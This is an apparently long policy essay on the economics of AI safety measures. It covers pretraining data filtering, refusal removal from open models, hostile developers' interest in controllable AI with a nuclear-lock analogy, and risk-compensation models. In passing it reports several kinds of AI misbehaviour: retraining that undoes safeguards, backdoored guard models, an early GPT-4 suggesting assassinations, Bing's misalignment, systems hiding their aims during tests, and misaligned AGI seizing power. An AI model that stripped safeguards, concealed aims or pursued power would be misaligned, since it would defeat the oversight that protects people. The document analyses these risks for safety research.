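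The researchers wanted to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Since experimenting with that material would be irresponsible, they used published science on subjects such as modifying viruses, which is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The first stage of their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the second stage, a small language model, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, selected which of the flagged documents to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training data.

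The two-stage filter added less than 1 percent to the number of operations needed for training. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Filtering's share of the total cost is more than 1 percent, though, since *Alignment Pretraining* needed about 20,000 chip-hours to train a model of the same size on about as much text. But a developer can filter its data once and train many models on it. The cost of filtering also depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so its share shrinks as models grow.

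O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but much worse on questions about the filtered subjects, as intended. The researchers first had to clean up the test on those subjects, because a model could get 46 percent of the original four-choice questions right just by choosing the longest answer.

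The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the kind of text they had removed. Earlier protections, added after pretraining, had generally failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest such attack reported on a language model with at least a billion parameters. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on the protection, so a company that fine-tunes a filtered model for its own purposes won't undo the filtering by accident. The other protections the researchers tested wore off quickly under the same training.

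The 10,000 steps aren't many in absolute terms, since the whole attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run the rest. They place more hope in how hard the text is to get. The stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. That hope seems reasonable if the attacker is an isolated amateur, but much less so if it is a government laboratory, which may already have the material.

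Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions they would otherwise have failed. Adding a second protection after pretraining blocked this, but no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker if the model is an agent that can find the passages itself and explain them to a beginner.

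Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that when other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, from almost any text. If so, filtering can do a lot to keep models from helping with biological weapons but little to prevent misaligned aims.

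These models were small by the standards of 2026 and lacked the usual training to follow instructions, and the test measured factual recall, which falls short of the ability to help make a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) later removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites its encouraging finding that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further and trained a model to get worse at a subject during pretraining, using ordinary medicine as a harmless test case. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

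*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and useful knowledge share words and concepts, so filtering the training data will remove some of both. It proposes marking the dangerous sentences instead, so that the model learns the material but also learns to refuse questions about it. That may suit a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone who removed the refusals from an open model could still get the dangerous knowledge.

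### Who would have to filter

Filtering training data moves the decision from users back to developers, which is a large advantage because there are so few developers. In February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, 69 percent of newly published models derived from mainstream open ones were based on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba filtered its training data, most new derivatives would eventually inherit the protection without their makers doing anything. A campaign aimed at users could not protect nearly as many models. Filtering would only protect future models, though, and existing ones would remain in circulation.

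Under the adoption rule, Alibaba has no strong reason to remove the material. The burden is small, but nearly all the benefit goes to other people, and customers in medicine or biology might complain. Rathi and Radford's work could help with those complaints. They found that a developer can teach the removed material back to a model fairly efficiently and offer that version only to trusted customers.

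Developers have started to filter training data, though often for other purposes. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they removed or whether it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published more than a year after *Deep Ignorance*, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new language model's training text, and leaves filtering for specific harms for later. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for biological models, which are trained on genetic or protein sequences. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, though other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model on those genomes.

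### Ordinary users and the few who want to do harm

The download figures allow two quite different conclusions. One is that built-in safety that burdens developers little works, because the great majority of people use the model unmodified. A teenager in distress or an angry ex-husband may ask a chatbot for something terrible without having heard of modified models, and a refusal could matter a great deal. Default versions also don't cheerfully encourage a user to build a bomb, as some modified models have done. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, told NPR that this encouragement worried him more than the information in those models.

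The other conclusion is that what most users do is irrelevant to catastrophic misuse, because the people who plan it are the most likely to look for a modified model. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people use an open model and 95 percent of them keep its refusals. If 100 of the million want to do serious harm and choose versions as everyone else does, the refusals cover 95 of the 100. If 80 of the 100 seek out a modified version, the refusals cover only 20. About 95 percent of all users keep the refusals in both cases, so no survey of downloads can distinguish them.

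10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use uncensored models. It classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or malware. The largest group was general chatbots. Many of the rest could have honest uses, and police and security researchers have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Serious criminals don't usually publish their tools, so a public code site is a poor place to study them.

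Attackers are using open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to the agency, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers combine ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

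The statement doesn't give the number of attackers who had removed a model's refusals. Attackers may not always need to, because a criminal and a company testing its own network can make the same request. Pretraining filters would probably help less in cybersecurity than in biology, since much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it. Some attackers buy stolen or illicit access to closed models from resellers, so keeping weights private makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

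Both conclusions seem right, but about different harms. For common harms, where the damage rises roughly with the number of people asking, built-in refusals take little effort and cover most use. They offer very little protection against a rare catastrophe that one capable person could cause, so that protection has to come from the model lacking the knowledge or ability to help. The models' limits still provide some of it. About 41 percent of the repositories that 10a Labs found are based on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop and far less capable than the best models. But people can also remove the safety measures from large models, and NPR cites an estimate that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

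### The dispute over restricting open models

In July 2026 these questions became a public argument in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. US officials also complained that Chinese developers had copied American models by distillation and then sold the results cheaply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet.

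David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. Supporters of open models also see the loss of control as a benefit, because no single company can decide who uses the technology or for what. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, feared that cutting off Chinese models would damage research, which depends on being able to take a model apart. *Deep Ignorance* is an example of research that needs open weights. OpenAI, which has published open models, said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework, but did not explain how the framework would treat open models.

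Each side has money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and would gain if open ones became harder to get. NVIDIA, which campaigned against blanket restrictions that same month, sells chips to everyone. Amodei's factual claim is still correct, and so is the reply that restrictions would mainly affect people with no bad intentions.

The two sides disagree most about what would happen without new open releases. If a criminal could do nearly as well with a stolen account or last year's model, a ban would greatly hamper researchers and improve safety little. But if the next open model can guide a beginner through a step that today's models can't, delaying its release by a year would help considerably. The answer probably varies by danger, which favours testing each model before release over a single rule for all open weights. Regulators could also make data filtering a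 condition of release for the most dangerous areas of biology, where the evidence for filtering is strongest and it takes little compute. Neither approach would affect models already in circulation, and Qwen's models alone had been downloaded 942 million times by March 2026.

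## Whether hostile developers want controllable systems

A hostile developer is one whose aims would harm other people if achieved, such as a terrorist group or a government that wants to crush its opponents. Appeals to its conscience will probably fail, but it may still adopt some safety measures because it wants its AI to obey it. Similarly, someone who plans to misuse an open model has good reason to remove its refusals, but no reason to remove its ability to follow instructions.

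### The argument from self-interest

The argument has four steps.

1. A hostile developer has goals that it wants its AI system to serve.
2. A system that disobeys can't reliably serve those goals.
3. The developer therefore wants a system that it can control.
4. If someone offers a cheap way to get that control, the developer will accept it.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, support most of this argument, although they mean it as a warning. They point out that companies already have strong incentives to improve alignment because it makes their products more useful. A malicious owner would have the same incentive, and would also be safer using an aligned system, since a badly aligned one might cause a disaster the owner didn't want.

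The LessWrong essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work better than people can. The essay argues that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole, so they will probably build systems that take orders.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) agree that nobody could use an AGI to establish a dictatorship if it wouldn't pursue their aims. But they give a reason to doubt that hostile developers need much control. Alignment comes in degrees, and a very powerful system that obeys only some of the time might still carry out one catastrophic order. That could be enough for a group planning a single attack, but a government planning to watch its population for decades needs a system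 that keeps obeying as orders change, a property Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment.

The argument also depends on the developer being able to tell when it lacks control. If a system with hidden aims behaved well in tests, its developer would see no reason to adopt another safety measure, however small the burden and however much it wanted control.

### Control by the owner and harmlessness to others

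An owner controls a system if it does what the owner wants and lets the owner correct it or switch it off. A system is harmless to others if it won't help anyone, including its owner, hurt them. Commercial products usually have both properties, because the company forbids dangerous uses and a model that obeys the company will refuse them. But if the owner wants to hurt people, a system the owner controls will help, so it isn't harmless.

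According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. When a tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but a hostile developer could stop training at the same point and save the cost of the rest.

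The table sorts some common safety measures by what a hostile owner would gain from them.

| Measure | Gain for a hostile owner |
|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | A more useful system |
| Testing for hidden aims | A warning that the system may turn on its owner |
| Monitoring AI agents | A chance to stop expensive mistakes |
| Blocking attempts to hijack an agent | Protection against rivals |
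| Securing the model's weights | Protection against theft |
| Refusing dangerous requests | None when the owner makes the requests |
| Filtering weapons-related biology from training data | None, and a loss if the owner wants a weapon |
| Pausing when protections are inadequate | Protection against an escape, at the price of delay |

A hostile developer can adopt a harmlessness measure without becoming any less dangerous itself, because the benefit it gets from refusals depends on who is asking. A dictatorship that offers a chatbot to the public doesn't want its citizens to learn how to make explosives, so it might keep the refusals in the public version and remove them from its own. It could also use a guard model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to block criticism of the government.

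The adoption rule $b + we \geq c$ covers hostile developers if $w$, the weight that a developer gives to other people's benefit, can be negative. Suppose a measure costs $400,000, saves the developer $1 million and spares the rest of the world an expected $20 million of harm. An indifferent developer adopts it because the private benefit exceeds the cost. A developer with a $w$ of −0.1 counts the harm prevented as a loss of $2 million. The measure's net value to that developer is −$1 million before its cost, so the developer would refuse it even if it were free. A hostile developer would adopt a control measure only if the private benefit outweighed both this kind of loss and the cost, which is plausible when the alternative is losing control of a powerful system.

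### Four developers with different attitudes to control

A hostile developer that didn't believe its system could escape control would have little reason to test for hidden aims. It would train the system to follow instructions and correct any disobedience it noticed. Among the companies in the AI Safety Index, Mistral, whose leaders play down the risks of advanced AI, comes closest to holding this belief, though it isn't hostile.

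Developers can release models that are obviously disobedient. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing training methods to make its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, less blatantly misaligned. They add that the failure may have been good for the world, because it drew attention to the problem without doing much harm. If a developer doubts the danger, seeing its own model disobey in a test would probably convince it more than a rival's warning.

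A developer in a race may believe the danger is real and accept it anyway. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth telling commanders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for treating procedural safeguards as liabilities and rewarding fast deployment over reliability. Whether the department is hostile depends on who is judging, but a government that most people would call hostile could reason the same way.

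A developer that accepts imperfect control may still want control. The Trump administration's national security memo on AI requires systems to be reliable, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. According to the same article, nobody has settled who may limit uses such as domestic surveillance: the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. That dispute is about harmlessness, whereas the contracts explicitly require control. A racing developer will probably adopt control measures that work quickly and skip any that delay deployment.

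A developer that wants to cause mass harm has reason to want a controllable AI unless it wants everyone dead. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group that plans such an attack and hopes to survive has good reason to want an AI that follows its orders and doesn't turn on it. It would also want an AI that doesn't refuse its requests. 10a Labs found malicious programs that use uncensored models, which suggests that people with harmful aims already choose such models. But a group that wanted everyone dead would have no reason to prevent an AI from escaping, since an AI that escaped and killed everyone would achieve the group's goal. Very few people are likely to want this, and they would have trouble training a frontier model themselves, but they might obtain someone else's.

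The last case is a developer that would welcome AI replacing humans. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, has publicly defended part of this view. In *The future of AI* (2026), he describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and argues against centralised control based on fear or safety. At a 2025 event, he said that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). He is not calling for humans to be destroyed, since he also said there that humans and AI could both flourish through decentralised cooperation.

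A developer that went further and hoped for human replacement would not mind losing control of its system. It would still want the system to work well enough to finish building, so it might use the same training methods as everyone else. But it would have no reason to build a reliable off switch or test for hidden aims. Sutton also expects future AI to keep learning from experience. If he is right, developers would have to repeat their tests as their systems changed, and this developer would be the least likely to do so.

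The argument that developers will adopt safety measures out of self-interest works best for training that makes a system obedient, which nearly every developer wants anyway. It is much weaker for measures that protect against a system that only appears obedient.

### Nuclear weapon locks

States have faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, someone must enter two different codes, at the same time or close together. Splitting the codes between two people stops either from arming the weapon alone.

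Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, infers from public documents how the locks work. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. The exact mechanism is secret, but Bellovin thinks the lock probably controls switches on the high-voltage path to the detonators. A tamper-resistant skin stops a thief from wiring around the lock. Separate devices protect against accidents. For example, a "weak link" fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can defeat its other protections.

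A permissive action link (PAL), a code lock on a nuclear weapon, keeps the weapon under its owner's control. It stops a thief or a rebellious officer from using the weapon, but a president with the codes can still destroy a city. The AI measures that a hostile developer might want are much like this, because they would keep a system under the developer's control without protecting the people it is used against.

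The United States first developed the locks because it had placed nuclear weapons in allied countries and did not fully trust its allies. President Kennedy ordered their installation in June 1962. The American military strongly opposed them, partly because it resented the suggestion that officers couldn't be trusted and partly because it feared a lock might stop a weapon from working when needed. According to Bellovin, the generals changed their minds when they realised that they could put locked weapons near the front line, because the Soviets couldn't use any they captured.

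Even then, adoption was slow and sometimes in name only. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974. US-based strategic missiles had locks by then, but Bellovin reports that the launch code was set to eight zeros. In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks. The United States had an enormous interest in controlling its nuclear weapons, yet took decades to install good locks and use them properly, and a hostile AI developer could easily be just as slow.

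The locks also protected leaders from their own side. Bellovin quotes a senior officer who worried that General Power, the head of the US bomber and missile force, was unstable and able to launch an attack. A dictator has at least as much reason to fear subordinates, and so might especially want a method for keeping an AI loyal to its owner, since the dictator would otherwise depend on the engineers who trained it.

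### Who got the locks and who didn't

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union accepted American help with PALs. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes American cooperation with the Soviets on the locks as an example of making a competitor safer for one's own sake. Bellovin, however, says the Soviets declined an American offer of PALs in 1971 because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", with roles for the military, the KGB and a political officer. Both accounts can be true if the two countries exchanged ideas but the Soviets turned down the device. In either case, the Soviets clearly wanted control over their weapons and had their own method of maintaining it.

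China asked for the technology in the 1990s, according to Bellovin. Consistent with this, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. But the Clinton administration refused to share the locks because it feared that China would learn too much about American weapons from them.

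The most instructive case is Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had a military coup the following year. After the coup, Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that political chaos there could lead to a catastrophic nuclear accident. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report on American debates over sharing security techniques with Pakistan after the 1998 tests and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many government nuclear experts favoured offering PALs because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere replied that the transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and some in the administration also feared revealing weapon designs.

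Pakistan also objected, because it suspected that American-made locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off its weapons. The United States did not share the locks. It spent almost $100 million over six years on other help with Pakistan's nuclear security, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007). Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details of its arsenal may have made that help less effective. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's former president, said in 2009 that his country had given American experts some insight into its command system and security procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*.

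Pakistan may have built simpler locks of its own for its nuclear weapons, but outsiders can't easily check. McDermott says in *PALs for Pals* that Pakistan still lacks permissive action links (PALs).

### Trust in a rival's safety device

A hostile AI developer could have the same suspicion about a free safety tool that Pakistan had about American locks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that someone might insert a backdoor into a system during training and later use it to control the system's behaviour. A guard model whose weights came from a rival could contain such a backdoor, and inspecting the weights might not reveal it. Suspicion could prevent adoption even if there is no backdoor, since a government may be unwilling to take the chance.

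Publishing a method is better than supplying a finished device. The recipient can read the code, rewrite it and train its own guard model on data it has checked, all without showing anyone its system. Supporters of sharing PALs had a similar idea. Lewis recalls a 1999 op-ed that called for the United States to declassify basic information about the locks. A country that learned the principles could have built its own version without having to trust foreign parts.

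This is easier for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because researchers already publish many safety methods. But a weapon's lock has one simple job, and Bellovin concludes that a designer should find the one path that every use must take and block it. AI has no obvious equivalent of that path, because its owner wants it to do thousands of different things and can't list every way it might disobey. The recipient would also need the skill to tell whether its own version worked.

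The supplier's fear of giving too much away also applies here. RAND warns that in making Chinese AI safer, the United States could also make it more capable. It suggests that discussing risk management protocols or accident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. It also argues that contact between experts now can make cooperation easier later. This approach seems sensible, but it would leave out much of the technical help a developer might need to keep control of its system.

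### Whether better control makes a hostile developer more dangerous

The strongest reason not to help a hostile developer control its AI is that the developer might use a controllable system to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", the principal being whoever the system serves. A totalitarian government could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance or to entrench its power, but might be afraid to use an unreliable one.

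Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because alignment techniques make AI predictable and useful. Their example is constitutional AI, in which one model gives feedback to train another. Its inventors at Anthropic acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Work on making an AI correctable carries a similar risk, since an owner who can correct the AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

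The usual reply is that losing control would be worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to take them from humanity. It might then kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, whereas a human dictator would probably want some people alive.

A simple model helps compare the two dangers. Let $d$ be the probability that the hostile developer deploys its system, $q$ the probability that it then loses control, $L$ the harm if it does, and $M$ the expected harm if it keeps control. The total expected harm is

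$$H = d\,[\,qL + (1-q)M\,]$$

Suppose the developer is certain to deploy, $L$ is 100 and $M$ is 30. If a free control method cuts $q$ from 20 to 5 percent, expected harm falls from 44 to 33.5. As long as nothing else changes, better control helps whenever $L$ is greater than $M$.

But other things would probably change. If poor control would have deterred the developer half the time, expected harm without the method was only 22, and the method raises it to 33.5. With these numbers, the method increases expected harm if the developer's chance of deploying without it was below about 76 percent. Better control could also raise $M$, because a reliable system can carry out longer and more ambitious plans. Even if the developer would have deployed anyway, the method increases total harm if $M$ exceeds about 41.

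These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The reply that losing control is worse also depends on who owns the AGI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that extinction or permanent dystopia is possible if vicious people order their AGI to attack first. In that case, $M$ could be close to $L$.

The case for sharing safety methods is stronger with developers that would deploy anyway. Poor control won't do much to deter a developer that doesn't believe in the danger or has decided to accept it, so helping it avoid an accident probably reduces the total harm. The case is weakest with a dictatorship that fears its own AI, because that fear may be what is keeping it from deploying. Unfortunately, both kinds of developer can use a published method.

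Withholding ordinary training methods would achieve little now, since companies develop them for profit and many are already public. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some new findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. They also suggest limiting malicious actors' access to large computing clusters and to the weights of powerful models. These restrictions might keep a terrorist group from getting a frontier system, but would do much less against a government with its own chips and researchers.

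The choice of what to publish therefore matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see fewer direct routes to misuse from research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar conditions, than from methods that steer a system towards new goals. Tests that reveal hidden disobedience also look promising, because they don't make a system more obedient by themselves and a bad result could give even a hostile developer a selfish reason to wait. The developer might use the result to fix the system and then misuse it, but only after finding a fix that worked.

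## Whether cheaper safety lowers total risk

A safety measure can work as intended and still leave the world no safer if the developer that adopts it then takes a risk it would otherwise have avoided. This is called risk compensation. Just as a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, a developer with a better guard model may release a more capable AI system or spend less time testing it.

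The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, of cars and other products, found little or no such effect. The evidence of this effect is stronger for NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than ordinary drivers do, because going slightly faster may win them the race.

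AI developers are in some ways more like the racing drivers. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, thinks people usually offset only part of the benefit of a seat belt or bicycle helmet by taking more risks, but companies trying to beat their rivals can offset all of it. If a slightly better model wins customers, a developer has a strong reason to trade any spare safety for performance, and its rivals then have to do the same or fall behind. The problem is worse when most of the harm would fall on other people and no regulator steps in.

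The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it achieved AGI.

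### Why a small safety advance may change nothing

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation turned it into a web app. In the model, a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which earns more if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so risk would fall if developers kept performance the same. But they may choose higher performance, because increasing it now adds less risk.

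At any given time, however, performance gains beyond a certain level are too expensive. A developer already at that limit can't turn extra safety into performance, so a safety advance reduces its risk. A developer well below the limit may turn all of a small advance into performance. In that case, total safety starts to rise only when the alignment tax has fallen far enough for developers to reach the limit.

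A worked example with invented numbers shows both cases. A developer chooses a level of performance $p$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of disaster is $kp$. Better safety methods lower $k$. The developer's payoff is

$$p - \lambda k p^2$$

The first term is the value of the performance. The second is the probability of disaster, $kp$, multiplied by the performance the developer would lose, $p$, and by the weight the developer gives to disaster, $\lambda$. For a careful developer $\lambda$ is 1, and for a careless one it is 0.25.

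A little more performance changes the payoff at a rate of $1 - 2\lambda kp$. The developer therefore increases performance until this rate falls to zero or it reaches the limit of 1:

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{2\lambda k}\right)$$

Below the limit, the risk is $k \times 1/(2\lambda k) = 1/(2\lambda)$. The $k$ cancels out, so safety methods don't change the risk. At the limit, the risk is $k$.

| $k$ | Careful developer's $1/(2\lambda k)$ | Performance chosen | Risk | Careless developer's $1/(2\lambda k)$ | Performance chosen | Risk |
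|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |

When $k$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the careful developer uses the whole improvement to increase performance. Its payoff rises from 0.31 to 0.42, so it would gladly adopt the new method, but nobody else would be any safer. Its risk starts to fall only when $k$ drops below 0.5, the point at which the developer reaches the limit. The careless developer is at the limit throughout, so every improvement lowers its risk.

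This is encouraging for a strategy aimed at less careful developers, because they are the least likely to be holding back for safety reasons. Modeling Cooperation likewise suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious.

The exact cancellation comes from the formula, and real compensation could be smaller. If the developer's loss from a disaster were $p^2$ instead of $p$, the same fall in $k$ from 0.8 to 0.6 would cut the careful developer's risk from 0.52 to 0.45. In the 2022 model, a safety improvement can also raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins the race.

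### When safety work backfires

The economist Philip Trammell has a simpler model in which safety work can backfire even without a competitor. People outside a developer do an amount $S$ of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable to make its system, $C$. The probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$, which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of $C + u$, where $u$ is how much better it considers life without advanced AI than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

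$$e^{-C/S}(C + u)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives $C = S - u$. When $S$ is no greater than $u$, the developer builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. Above that point, the probability of survival is

$$e^{-(1 - u/S)}$$

If a developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, its $u$ is zero, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. A positive $u$ is more plausible, because most people would much rather live without advanced AI than die. With a positive $u$, more safety work makes survival less likely, because it leads the developer to build something it would otherwise have left alone. More safety work would make survival more likely only if the developer thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe.

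Trammell compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. But once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight. Pilots had little to gain by taking more risks in response, since even reckless flying would save passengers only a little time and money.

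The same thing happens in the model if capability has an upper limit. In the table, $u$ is 1, and the last two columns limit capability to 3.

| Safety work $S$ | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

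With a limit, survival becomes less likely at first and then more likely. Guest and colleagues call the risk of getting stuck in the middle the "dangerous valley problem". Trammell suggests looking for safety work that helps most with moderately capable systems that developers were going to release anyway, and less with powerful ones that they are holding back out of fear. He also suggests combining safety requirements with a cap on capability, which would stop developers from trading safety for capability.

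Overconfidence can make compensation worse. Suppose a new method lowers $k$ in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.6, but the careful developer believes it lowers $k$ to 0.4. The developer will run at full performance, and its risk will rise from 0.50 to 0.60. A developer with little testing experience could easily make this mistake with a free tool, because a badly run test makes a model look safe.

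### Whether developers are holding back

Trammell's model depends on safety concerns holding developers back a lot. One reader replied that no such restraint exists now and that it may never exist. If developers are already going nearly as fast as they can, they have little room to speed up in response to safety work, so that work is straightforwardly good. Trammell mostly agreed about the present, but he expects more restraint when developers can build systems that offer enormous benefits and pose large risks.

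The same reader thought that safety work could help even then. If most developers were holding back, the main danger would be a developer that underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. A lot of technical safety research gives developers a shared picture of how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Another reader thought that developers and safety researchers mostly disagree about the facts rather than their goals. Trammell replied that this hardly changes the logic if they disagree only about the overall size of the risk, but matters much more if they disagree about how well extra safety work protects against more capable systems.

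Laggards' behavior so far suggests that they hold back very little. xAI, for example, released Grok 4.20 despite its worse results on several safety tests. This lack of restraint is bad news for adoption, but it also means that these developers have little caution to relax. Risk compensation seems more likely at a developer that sometimes delays or restricts models because of danger, since a good safeguard removes its reason to do so.

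### How much of the benefit a race could use up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three companies in a race would offset part of the risk reduction from cheaper safety by going faster. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Each company decides what share of its compute to use to make AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three stand to gain.

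In Gan's model, each company initially spends half its compute on capability research. The initial probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, an input Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies didn't react, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But in the model they raise capability research to 61 percent of compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For several larger improvements, the faster race offsets 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

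In this model, better safety methods help considerably, and compensation takes away at most about a third of the gain. But a rule limiting every company's capability research helps far more, and the best such rule lowers the risk to about 6 percent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed in September 2026. Its terms include safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Under the model, the accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

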